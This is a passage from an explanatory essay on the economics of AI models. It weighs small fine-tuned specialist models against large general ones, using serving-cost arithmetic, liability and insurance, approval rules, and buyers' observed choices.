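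Developers of the best models also gain an advantage over makers of free ones. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten these developers less than it seems, because the developers' new models are both more capable and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A company that wants to build a specialist system can start from one of these open models.

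### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that agents should do most of their work with models small enough to run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. An agent typically uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities repeatedly, and its software may accept only one output format. A small model can learn that format in a few hours of fine-tuning.

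They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They suggest that a company start with a large model, record its calls, remove private data and group the calls into recurring tasks. The company can then fine-tune a small model for each task, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and keep the large model for harder requests.

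Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that a large shared service may still be cheaper, because its supplier can keep the computers busy. Suppose a company's own server costs $2 an hour and can handle 10,000 small-model requests an hour. At full capacity, each request costs 0.02 cents. A request to a shared general model might cost ten times as much, 0.2 cents. The company's own server is cheaper only if it handles more than 1,000 requests an hour. The shop's refund program gets 1,000 a day, about 42 an hour, so each request would cost nearly 5 cents on its own server. The shop would also need someone to maintain the server.

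They consider the question open and expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. They attribute the dominance of large models partly to past investment in central data centres and to tests that reward general ability. But a small model can also be general. If a cheap general model does the job with only written instructions, the shop gets most of the saving without fine-tuning.

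### Who pays for failures

Liability can lead a buyer to choose a specialist by raising the cost of a failure. If a wrong prescription costs a clinic $50,000, the $0.9 million specialist pays for itself after avoiding 18 failures, which takes 900 patients with a 2-percentage-point advantage. The clinic has much less reason to pay for the more reliable system if patients bear the loss instead of the clinic or its insurer.

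An insurer can probably also price cover for a narrow system more easily, since fewer kinds of claim are possible and past claims are a better guide to future ones. For a general assistant with access to a bank account, the insurer might limit the cover or require the shop to cap the assistant's payments. The shop could meet that condition by restricting the assistant, without building a specialised model.

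Regulation has a similar effect when it requires approval for each use. If approval costs the same for both kinds of system, the cost difference between them stays at $0.9 million and the general model is still cheaper at 23 or more uses. Its advantage shrinks only if its approval costs more, for example because a regulator wants evidence that its other abilities don't interfere. Approval also slows replacement. If every new model needs another year of review, a specialist system has longer to earn back its cost.

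### What buyers choose

Most buyers whose choices are known have bought a general model and given it a narrow job. Most of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed did this without training the model further. Weave and Ultra had more reason to fine-tune because their jobs are physical and repeat all day.

Buyers also change models often, and each change could mean fine-tuning again. The extra work is easiest to justify for a task that recurs constantly, such as matching freelancers to jobs on Upwork, where a small saving on each match adds up.
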